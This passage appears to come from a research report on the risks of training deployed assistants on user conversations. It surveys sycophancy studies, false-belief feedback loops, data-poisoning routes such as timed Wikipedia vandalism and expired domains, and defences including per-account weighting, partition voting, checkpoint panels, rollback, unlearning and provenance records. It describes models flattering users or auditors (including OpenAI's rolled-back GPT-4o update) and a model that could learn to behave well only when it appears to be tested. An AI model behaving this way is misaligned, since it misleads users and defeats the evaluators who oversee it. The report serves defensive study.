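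A user's wording or earlier statements can change a model's answer, even if the user never states a party. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in three countries, replacing neutral or partisan terms with those preferred by a rival side while keeping the question the same. This reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed models. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT political statements through its memory and custom instructions, then asked eight questions on other topics. The answers varied with the politics those statements implied, but the study compared the answers' content without checking their accuracy.

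Deployed assistants differ in how they respond to a user's political identity. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users revealed a political identity in small talk and then all asked the same question. Claude refused to give most users a direct answer and engaged more with conservatives, but didn't move towards their views. Grok adapted its answers even on topics where the user had expressed no view, such as gun control. These patterns changed between versions, so the results of auditing one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

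Personal profiles seem less worrying in tests with correct answers. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models on difficult exam questions in philosophy and law. Models became less accurate when the user stated a wrong opinion, but adding personal information did not significantly change how often they agreed with it in eight of the nine models for philosophy and seven for law. For such questions, the user's claim in the conversation seems to matter more than what the assistant knows about the user.

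Exam questions are rarely political, however, so the result may not hold for disputed news. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) proposes a more relevant benchmark, which tests whether a model gives the same facts to different demographic groups. Developers who train a model continually would need to repeat such a test after each update, because users may reward answers that agree with them, which would make the model's answers differ between groups.

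### Why models may converge instead

So far, models from different developers often resemble each other. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites one study that placed 96.3% of models in the libertarian-left quarter of a political map, but it also cites work that found a difference between Chinese and Western models. When people rated models' default answers for *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), every model except Grok received more approval on average from liberals than from conservatives.

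Some of this apparent agreement may depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, link the left-leaning results of standard questionnaires to models' tendency to adapt their answers to whoever they infer is testing them. Models could therefore give similar answers in an audit but still answer their own audiences differently.

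A stronger reason for optimism is that conversations with a model can move people towards the evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. According to the Science Media Centre, 99% of the AI's arguments in a checked sample were true.

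Later experiments have repeated the effect and helped to explain it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found that a conversation with GPT-5.2 reduced belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points after a chat on an unrelated topic. In a separate study with GPT-4, the usual conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points, but the reduction was only 3.8 points when the researchers told the model not to use evidence or reasoned argument. The estimated effect of the GPT-5.2 conversation was 4.5 points smaller for Republicans than for Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that either party's supporters cannot be persuaded.

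Another team found a smaller effect with a different model. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with people who held negative views of the vaccine. Belief fell by 7.1 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a person. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) had found no meaningful difference between labelling the chatbot an AI and labelling it a person, so trust in machines is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in belief.

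These results show that an assistant can bring people with different views closer to the same evidence. But the researchers chose the assistant and told it to argue against the participants' beliefs. An assistant trained on the approval of people who hold those beliefs might learn to support the beliefs instead. *Just the Facts* also never gave the model false evidence to use, so its experiments do not show that factual arguments must be true to persuade. If all assistants shared an error, they could persuade people of it in the same way.

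### How a shared error could feed itself

If users repeat an assistant's mistake about the Sunday ferry in later chats and the developer trains on those chats, the new checkpoint may repeat the mistake more confidently, and users may take that confidence as confirmation. The claim then appears to have more evidence behind it, although nobody has checked a timetable.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop mathematically. In its model, users and an AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes new observations and also learns the AI's estimate, which combines the estimates of all users. Users treat the AI's estimate as independent information, although it already contains their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice.

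Let N be the number of users plus the one AI, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that users give the AI's. In a full trip from users to AI and back, the confidence that comes from repetition is multiplied by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this is below 1, the echoes fade and new observations lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while the evidence from new observations grows only steadily, so early chance errors eventually outweigh all later evidence. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push it above 1.

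The result depends on how λ₁ changes with the number of users. If the AI gave all its users together no more weight than one person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the error would persist only if users trusted the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to discount each voice in a large group. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and evidence from outside the loop, which would work against lock-in.

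They also simulated 100 users who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that could read all their views. On four contentious topics, the group converged on one extreme. GPT-4.1-Nano played both the users and the authority, so part of the convergence may reflect that model's tendencies. The views changed through text in the context, and no weights were trained.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues examined whether the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages changed over time in WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations. Variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three changes of model version. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. New versions differ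 in many ways, so the study cannot show that training on users' beliefs caused these declines, and a loss of variety does not mean that anyone adopted a false belief.

Newer work treats the design of the feedback loop as something developers can choose. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how writing styles become more alike, and varies whether people share one model and whether their writing affects its later behaviour. For facts, the choice involves a trade-off. Pooling feedback suppressed divergence in Törnberg and colleagues' experiments, but it also puts more users into the same loop, where a common mistake can return to all of them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes risks in both pooling and personalisation, and recommends limited personalisation with safeguards for diversity. Developers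 could also pool feedback in ways that reward agreement between people who usually disagree, an option discussed in the section on who decides which sources count.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between models supports a claim to the extent that they would be less likely to agree on it if it were false. The strength of this evidence is the ratio

P(both models give the claim | it is true) / P(both models give the claim | it is false)

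Suppose two models each answer 80% of true-or-false questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so an answer they agree on is correct 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, both are right on about 76% of questions and both are wrong on about 16%, so an answer they agree on is correct only 82% of the time, barely above the 80% for one model alone.

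*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models were equally accurate, averaging their forecasts would reduce random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts. Some of the correlation may come from the events themselves, because an unexpected result makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

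Shared errors also appear on questions with fixed answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In a small exploratory comparison of GPT-4.1 and Claude models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that the wrong answers they shared were often answers each model gave consistently, so high confidence is not a reliable sign that a shared answer is right.

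Developers could track this risk with a measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). The measure is the share of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one of them is wrong. If this share rose after an update, the models would have become less useful as checks on each other, even if both had become more accurate.

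When two models agree on a new claim about the ferry, the value of their agreement as evidence depends on how each model learned the claim. If one learned of the cancellation from the company's notice and the other from passengers who found the harbour empty, their agreement is good evidence that the ferry was cancelled. If both learned it from the same mistaken post, or if one trained on chats in which users repeated the other's answer, the second model adds almost no evidence.

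## Checks before an update is released, and repair afterwards

A developer that trains on users' messages cannot rely on other models as a check if those models learn from the same people, so it needs to check the update itself. It can filter the incoming data, limit each contributor's weight, test the new checkpoint and release it to a few users first. After the full release, it can monitor the answers and restore an earlier checkpoint if necessary. Each stage stops only some of the false claims about the Sunday ferry.

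### Which messages to admit

A simple filter discards messages that nearly duplicate one another or come from accounts with a record of abuse. It would catch 900 copies of one sentence, but probably not 900 versions reworded by a language model. A stricter filter could reject any claim to which the current checkpoint assigns a very low probability. It would block the claim that Marseille is the capital of France, but it would also block surprising true news, and it would admit a false ferry timetable that looks as plausible as the real one.

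Developers could instead require independent support. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, suggest trusting an item from the web only if it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. They leave the details to future work. The weak point is that one operation can run a great many sites, as the Pravda network does.

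Data can also change after someone has checked it. Many public training collections are lists of web addresses whose contents each user downloads later. Carlini and colleagues calculated that anyone could gain control of at least 0.01% of each collection for under US$60 a year by buying expired domains. The remedy is to record a digital fingerprint of the original content and reject downloads that don't match it. But harmless changes, such as resizing an image, also alter the fingerprint. Of 3.3 million images in one collection, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched. A developer who checks a page about the ferry should therefore train on the copy it checked rather than fetch the page again.

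### How much each account should count

Suppose 30 accounts send 900 messages claiming that the ferry still runs on Sundays, while 300 people send one message each correctly saying that it no longer does. The false claim's share of the training signal depends on whether the developer counts messages or accounts.

| What counts | False claim | True claim | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 900 | 300 | 75% |
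| The square root of each account's messages | 164 | 300 | 35% |
| Every account once | 30 | 300 | 9% |
| Every account once, but the attacker has 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 77% |

The developer counts each account once by dividing the loss on each message by the number of messages its account sent about the claim. This requires software that can recognise the same claim in different words. In the simplified example of Paris and Marseille, where a model's probabilities match the share of each answer in its data, this weighting would cut the probability of the false answer from 75% to 9%.

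The last row shows that the limit's effectiveness depends on how well accounts can be proven to belong to different people. Requiring a payment or a phone number makes fake accounts more expensive, but it also keeps out some honest users. The protection is also weaker for subjects that fewer people write about. If each convincing account cost US$5, an attacker would need US$1,500 to match the 300 people who wrote about this ferry, but only US$50 to match ten people who wrote about a smaller one. Equal weights also ignore how much each source knows, so the ferry company's own notice would count for no more than a passenger's guess.

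### Trimmed means and separate partitions

Some training methods limit the influence of bad contributors without first identifying them. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses a setting in which many machines propose changes to a model's weights and some of them may send anything. With a trimmed mean, the server discards the highest and lowest proposals for each weight (a fixed fraction β at each end) and averages the rest.

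Suppose eight honest contributors propose changes of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 to one weight, and two attackers propose −10. The ordinary average is −1.2, which moves the weight the wrong way. Discarding the two lowest and two highest proposals and averaging the rest gives about 0.92, close to the honest average of 1.0.

For m contributors with n examples each, of whom a share α are bad, Yin and colleagues show that the error is at most on the order of

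α/√n + 1/√(nm)

if β is set at least as high as α. The first term is the damage that bad contributors can do, and the second is the ordinary error from limited data. For loss functions with a single, sharply curved minimum, no method can achieve a better rate.

User messages fit the guarantee's assumptions badly. It treats honest contributors as random samples from the same source, but island residents write about the ferry and almost nobody else does. If 10,000 users contribute, trimming 5% at each end discards the 500 highest and 500 lowest proposals for each weight. Those could include everything the 300 passengers reported. An account with one message also has n = 1, so the first term does not shrink. The bound can also weaken as the model grows. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees*, a 2022 analysis under weaker assumptions, puts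 the trimmed mean's error at up to √d times the best achievable, where d is the number of weights. For 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000.

Training separate models on separate parts of the data guarantees that an individual answer will stay the same unless some minimum number of examples is added or removed. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups. The developer trains one model on each group, and the models vote on every answer. Adding or removing an example affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. If 400 of 500 models answer that the ferry has stopped and 100 answer that it runs, an attacker has to change at least 150 votes, and so add or remove at least 150 examples, to alter the result.

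The strength of the guarantee depends on how clearly the models agree. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted or removed training images when reading handwritten digits, but against only nine when classifying small colour photographs.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 groups and trained a model with a billion weights on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the combined model choose a different valid tool call. The combined model picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without training. But an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when the models ran one after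 another on a single processor, and running them at once would need far more hardware.

In a separate experiment with 20 groups, an attacker controlled 10% of the preference data. The attack succeeded in up to 48.9% of cases against a single model and up to 5.7% against the vote. The experiment tested only one known attack, and a vote among 20 groups can guarantee an answer only if no more than nine examples are changed.

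A developer could assign accounts, rather than messages, to groups. The 900 false ferry messages from 30 accounts would then affect at most 30 of 500 votes. The guarantee would still fail against a thousand fake accounts, or if the checkpoint from which all 500 models start already contained false claims. This method also tends to reject rare facts, because a true report from 20 people reaches at most 20 of the models and would normally be outvoted.

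### Waiting before training

False claims often attract corrections, so a developer can wait for those corrections before training. Carlini and colleagues showed how false claims can enter the training data of a developer that doesn't wait. English Wikipedia publishes a copy of all its articles twice a month, and developers train on these copies because the site forbids automated collection from its live pages. The copying takes nearly a day and follows a predictable order, so a vandal can edit an article just before it is copied. Even if volunteers undo the edit minutes later, it stays in the copy.

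Using the public edit history and making no edits themselves, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get a malicious edit into 6.5% of English articles. Bans and limits on rapid editing would lower that figure, while repeated attempts on one article could raise its risk. For the other languages they examined, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

One proposed defence was to hold each copy for a while and apply corrections from trusted moderators before publishing it. Extending the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of vandalism that editors undo in time from 50% to 90%. The remaining 10% would include edits to quiet pages, false statements too subtle for reviewers to notice, and vandalism that new accounts keep putting back.

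Holding messages back before training helps only if somebody checks them in the meantime. Volunteers watch Wikipedia's pages, but no similar group reads private chats, so the developer would have to use the time to look for linked accounts or compare claims with published sources. The hold also delays correct information. With a one-day hold and a five-hour training cycle, a message takes at least 29 hours to affect the assistant. If the ferry company announces at six on Saturday evening that it has cancelled Sunday's crossings, the updated checkpoint arrives at eleven on Sunday night at the earliest, too late for Sunday's passengers.

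### Testing the same facts at every checkpoint

After training, the developer can ask each checkpoint a fixed panel of questions about facts that should not have changed, such as capitals and past election results. Recording the log-likelihood difference D for each question reveals a decline before the answer flips. The developer needs to compare each checkpoint with a fixed reference checkpoint as well as the previous one, because small declines can add up. If the developer tolerates a drop of 0.05 per update, a fact whose D starts at +3.5 can reach zero in 70 updates, or about 15 days at Cursor's pace, without failing any test.

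A panel is better at detecting widespread forgetting than a targeted attack. If an update damages a share s of all stable facts at random, the chance that a panel of N facts contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

If one fact in a thousand is damaged, a panel of 1,000 randomly chosen questions has a 63% chance of including at least one damaged fact, and a panel of 3,000 has a 95% chance. But a campaign that changes only one fact, such as a ferry timetable, will go undetected unless the panel tests that fact. Developers could add questions on subjects that users have disputed in recent messages. They should keep the panel out of the training data, because a model trained on the panel's answers could pass even if its knowledge of similar facts had deteriorated.

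Direct questions can miss damage. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models named the right capitals but failed at decisions that depended on them. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that models with individual facts changed completed sentences with the new answer far more reliably than they judged whether the same statement was true. In *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), planted facts appeared in direct answers but carried over much less well to multi-step reasoning, especially in smaller models. A good panel would therefore test each fact with a direct question, a true-or-false statement and a task that depends on it, such as planning a weekend on the island.

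Changeable facts are harder to test because a new answer may be correct. When a ferry company cancels a service, hundreds of people may mention it within hours. Many will repeat the wording of the announcement, and some will have opened accounts only to ask about it. A coordinated campaign can produce the same sudden burst of similar messages that contradict the model's current answer. An alarm that blocks every such burst will keep the assistant out of date when people most need an update. A better alarm would start a search for evidence outside the chats, such as the company's own notice.

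### Evaluations that expire

Some checks, particularly those by outside evaluators, take much longer than five hours. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that an evaluation is valid only for the weights tested. Today's procedures assume that a developer trains a model, freezes it, has it evaluated and then releases it unchanged. If the weights keep changing during use, the evaluation no longer applies to the model people are using.

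The article gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to help with cyberattacks. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If training rewards satisfied users, the assistant may gradually refuse less often, even if nobody attacks it. Nothing protects its safety training from this, because the updates change the same weights that store that training. Testing more often is risky if the test conversations enter the training data, because the model could learn to behave well only when a conversation resembles a test.

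The Initiative proposes limits on how far a model may drift from its evaluated state, logs of each update, a separation between stable and changeable parts of the model, and continuous certification. It acknowledges that none of these is fully developed. A drift limit, for instance, needs a measure of distance, but a small change in the weights can reverse an answer.

The argument applies most strongly to a model whose weights change between tests. Cursor avoids this problem by testing every checkpoint before release, so its test results match what it ships. An outside institute can't do the same, because a company that releases a checkpoint every five hours could release 144 during a 30-day evaluation. The institute could still assess the update process, including which tests can block a release and who may overrule them.

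### A trial release that missed the problem

Developers often give a new checkpoint to a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. This can reveal faults that affect many conversations, but it is a poor test of facts that few people ask about. If people ask about the ferry 200 times a day and 1% of users have the new checkpoint, it receives about two of those questions a day. Monitoring after the full release covers more questions, but it relies on somebody noticing the error.

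OpenAI rolled back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o even though the update had passed a trial release. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

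For example, suppose the main signal subtracts one point from the score of a flattering reply, and each of three changes adds 0.4. With any one change, the net effect is still -0.6. With all three, it is +0.2, so training makes flattery more common, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

The combined update also did generally well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reaction. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to earn approval would tend to score well on it.

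The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions in the model's context) to limit the harm. On Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the A/B test results look good.

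OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. The update was an occasional large release rather than part of a rapid cycle. The fault was in the model's manner. A false ferry timetable would probably have lasted longer, because far fewer people would have seen it and most of them would not have known it was wrong.

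### Rollback and retraining

Rolling back to a checkpoint from before the first false message removes a planted claim completely, but it also removes everything else the model has learned since that checkpoint. If a developer updates the model every five hours and discovers a campaign after 12 days, rollback discards about 57 updates. The developer also has to clean its stored data, because training on conversations with the bad checkpoint could plant the claim again.

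To keep the good updates, the developer can go back to the last clean checkpoint and retrain without the bad data. This is very expensive if the false claim came from pre-training, but if it came from last week's messages, the developer has to repeat only a week of updates. Repeating training on ratings is harder. As Jackson and colleagues explain, feedback works best on the checkpoint that produced the rated responses, and the retrained model would have a different history from that checkpoint.

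Retraining also fails if the developer overlooks some of the bad data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) cites earlier work in which the overlooked examples put the hidden trigger back into the new model. If a campaign sent 2,500 messages and the developer found 90% of them, 250 would remain. Souly and colleagues needed that many documents to plant a trigger, although a false fact seems to take more. Finding the rest depends on good records, the subject of the next section. Schoepf and Foster also developed a way to remove a trigger when only part of the poisoned data is known. It reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

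### Unlearning

Unlearning changes the current weights to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain examples. Many methods raise the loss on those examples, the reverse of ordinary training, while also training on other data to limit damage to the model's other knowledge and abilities.

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use an earlier checkpoint instead. They train a copy of it on the bad documents alone, measure how its weights change and subtract that change from the current model:

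w_new = w − α(w₁ − w₀)

Here w is the current model, w₀ is the earlier checkpoint, w₁ is the same checkpoint after training on the bad documents, and α sets the strength of the correction. The correction was tested on a benchmark in which models are trained on false documents about well-known subjects and then answer 1,051 questions about them.

| Stage | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | OLMo-2-7B accuracy |
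|---|---|---|
| Before the false documents | 64.8% | 49.8% |
| After the false documents | 44.3% | 37.6% |
| Repaired with the most recent clean checkpoint | 64.0% | 47.8% |
| Repaired with the oldest checkpoint tried | 59.4% | 45.7% |
| Repaired with the best other method | 49.2% | 40.3% |
| Repaired with the worst other method | 26.1% | 21.3% |

With the most recent clean checkpoint, the method recovered 96% of the lost accuracy in Llama and 84% in OLMo. The best alternative recovered less than a quarter, and the worst made both models even less accurate. But in this test the models learned nothing worth keeping after the false documents, so an ordinary rollback would have restored all the lost accuracy.

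In another test, closer to the choice a developer faces, Rezaei and colleagues trained OLMo on facts about 200 invented authors and then tried to remove 20 of the authors. A judge model matched answers about those 20 to the original facts 81% of the time before unlearning and 16% afterwards. The share of acceptable answers about the other authors fell from 94% to 82%. Unlearning therefore left some of the unwanted facts in place and damaged some that the developer wanted to keep.

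*RESTOR* (2024), which introduced the false-documents benchmark, found that models recovered a fact more easily if they had been confident of it beforehand. A model's answer about the capital of France should therefore be easier to repair than its answer about a recent ferry timetable.

Information may remain in a model even after unlearning stops the model from giving it in an answer. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compared six methods on three models. Emphasising certain keywords in the prompt was enough to recover much of the supposedly removed knowledge. Methods that removed more tended to ruin the model's general performance. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) used the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens to recover information that unlearning had targeted.

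Such hidden traces are a serious problem when the aim is to protect private data. They would matter less for a false claim if they stayed hidden, but continual training could revive the claim. The same paper cites several studies in which training on related material revived forgotten knowledge, and an assistant's users would supply related material whenever they discussed the ferry. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) shows that models can also infer a removed fact from others that unlearning left in place. Deleting the statement about the ferry is therefore not enough if the assistant has also learned that the island's café closes on Sundays because no boat arrives.

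### Editing

Editing replaces one answer with another by changing selected weights. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) sets out the usual standard, under which an edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer and its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Editing is attractive for urgent corrections because the developer needs to know only the right answer, not which messages caused the wrong one. However, the gaps described above between direct answers, true-or-false judgements and multi-step reasoning were found in edited models, so an assistant might state a corrected ferry timetable but still plan trips using the old one.

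Repeated edits can do damage that the usual tests miss. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits in a row with five combinations of model and method. Three of the five edited models fell to the level of random guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although every edit appeared successful and unrelated answers seemed intact. A developer who corrected ten facts a day would reach 1,000 edits in just over three months.

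A gentler method left the exam score of a 7-billion-weight model unchanged to four decimal places but changed how the model handled evidence. Anand gave the model passages that contradicted facts he had not edited, and measured how strongly it favoured its own answer over the one in the passage. This preference varied widely from fact to fact before the edits, and the spread was 36% smaller afterwards. He interprets this as a loss of the ability to judge which documents to believe. An assistant with this fault could pass a panel of direct questions and still give too much weight to a false web page about the ferry.

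## Recording where training data came from

To retrain a model without a false claim, a developer has to find every training example that came from it. Searching for the user's words may turn up nothing, because software may have rewritten the message before training. A provenance record therefore needs to link each message to the examples based on it, and each example to the updates that used it.

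### What a record has to hold

Suppose a user tells an assistant that Harbour Bridge has closed, and the developer's software paraphrases the message to make a training example. The two entries in the record could look like this.

| Field | User's message | Training example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Account 7f3a (a code, not a name) | Message 91c4 |
| Time | Monday, 08:10 | Monday, 08:40 |
| Type of account | Consumer, two years old | Developer's paraphrasing software, version 5 |
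| Consent and licence | User allows training | Same as the message |
| Content hash | 91c4… | e07b… |
| Transformation | None | Name removed, text paraphrased |
| Used in | No update directly | Update 212, which produced checkpoint 212 |

The developer can use the account code to count each contributor once without storing a name beside the text, and the account type to give official notices extra weight. Consent can change, so the entry should record the user's consent setting when the text was written and any later withdrawal. Each checkpoint also needs an entry that names its parent, the checkpoint its training started from.

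*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard format for such records from W3C, the organisation that sets web standards, divides provenance into entities, activities and agents. In the example, the message, the paraphrase and the checkpoints are entities; the paraphrasing and the update are activities; and the user and the developer are agents. PROV lets different systems exchange records, but it does not check them. The documentation of prov, a Python library for the format, points out that a record contains somebody's account of what happened, and that two conflicting accounts can both be valid. How complete a record is depends on the software that writes it, and copying the text without the record breaks the link between them.

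### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A stored hash therefore shows whether a message has changed. It doesn't hide a short message, since anyone could hash "Harbour Bridge has closed" and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to the text before hashing prevents this.

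A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer applies a private key to the hash of a text, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true or that the key's rightful owner used it.

A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one, called the root. With four items, the developer hashes the first two hashes together, then the last two, and then hashes the two results to get the root. Changing any item changes the root. To prove that item 3 is in the tree, the developer reveals the item, the hash of item 4 and the combined hash of items 1 and 2. Anyone can then recompute the root from these. The length of the proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, so proving that one example is in a set of a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual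 32 bytes each. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) uses this property to verify parts of recorded speech.

### Proving what an update contained

When a developer releases a checkpoint, it can publish the root for that update and keep the data private. *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking training runs, publishes only the Merkle roots of the starting model and the training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hashes each example together with its source, licence and processing history, so the developer can't change those undetected either. If the user asks whether update 212 used her report, the developer can give her the paraphrase, its entry, its random number and the 20 hashes, and she can recompute the published root.

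Proving that an item was absent requires a second tree, with the hashes of all the texts in numerical order. If the disputed text has the hash 5000, the developer reveals two entries, 4990 and 5012, and proves that they are neighbours. This shows that 5000 is absent as long as the whole list is in order, which an auditor has to confirm once. The same text must always have the same place in this tree, so the hashes can't include secret random numbers. Without them, outsiders could test guesses against the hashes the developer reveals. The proof also covers only the exact wording, so a reworded version such as "Harbour Bridge is shut" has a different hash and could still be in the update.

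Neither proof shows that the developer trained on the listed data and nothing else. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger of this kind and acknowledges that the ledger protects the records but does not prove that the training followed them. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tried to provide that proof. At every training step, their software records hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the step. The software signs each entry and links it to the previous one. It also reruns a random 1% of the steps to check that the recorded data produce the recorded change in the weights.

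For a model with 2 billion weights, this made training at most 1.19 times as slow and raised memory use by at most 1.11 times. In tests, the system detected added, removed or swapped data with near certainty at the amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning. The tests spread the tampering evenly over the run, however. If a developer tampers with k steps, the chance of rerunning at least one of them is

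1 − 0.99ᵏ

which is 95% for 300 steps but 1% for a single step. One false report about a bridge might take up only one step.

Liu and Sharma's system also has no check for the models most people use, because outsiders can reach most large assistants only through a company's service. If the developer publishes only the weights, the system can guard against undeclared additions to the training data. It can check for both undeclared and missing data only if the developer also discloses the data and training procedure. The system also assumes that the developer can't forge the output of a sealed program on its own machines. Kimi K2.5, the model that Cursor built on, has about 500 times as many weights as the largest model Liu and Sharma tested.

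### A false report about a bridge

The Harbour Bridge report shows how the record can be useful even without such proofs. The user writes on Monday at 08:10, and half an hour later the developer's software removes her name and paraphrases the message. Update 212 uses the paraphrase. The developer releases checkpoint 212 at 15:00 and another checkpoint every five hours after that.

On Thursday at 16:00, the road authority announces that the bridge never closed. Police had stopped traffic for ten minutes on Monday morning. The developer searches the record for the bridge and finds message 91c4, which links to example e07b, which in turn links to update 212. Searching the update's data for the user's original sentence would have found nothing.

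Only update 212 used the example, but every later checkpoint started from weights that the update had changed. The parent entries show 14 descendants, checkpoints 213 to 226. Counting 212 itself, 15 checkpoints are affected, and 211 is the last clean one. The record also lists the chats about the bridge with any of these 15 checkpoints. In two of them, the assistant had called the bridge closed and the user had repeated the claim. Both chats were queued for update 227, so the developer removes them.

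The developer can now return to checkpoint 211 and repeat the later updates without example e07b. It can also prove to the road authority that the new version of update 212 does not contain that text. The developer can't tell from the record whether the example changed anyone's answer. "Affected" here means only that a checkpoint descends from the update. Comparing the log-likelihood difference for the bridge question in checkpoints 211 and 212 would show whether the update as a whole shifted the answer. The developer can then try to estimate how much of the shift came from one example by using training-data attribution, the subject of the next section.

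### Signed photographs and files

If the user had sent a photograph of a barrier on the bridge, the file might have carried a signed history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for these histories, called Content Credentials, which can record the camera or AI system that produced a file and any edits to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates the first consumer camera with the feature to October 2023. It also notes that credentials are optional, and that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them.

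Even intact credentials do not prove that a picture shows what it seems to show. C2PA (2025) states that they do not establish whether the provenance data are true. A genuine photograph of a barrier could have been taken during last year's repairs, or at another bridge.

The signatures are also weaker than they look. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard and concluded that it achieves neither of the two security goals it claims. They changed the location stored in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro phone, and an approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. They also found that an attacker could replace the trusted timestamp unnoticed. Earlier, a photographer had got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. After Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, one tool still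 reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

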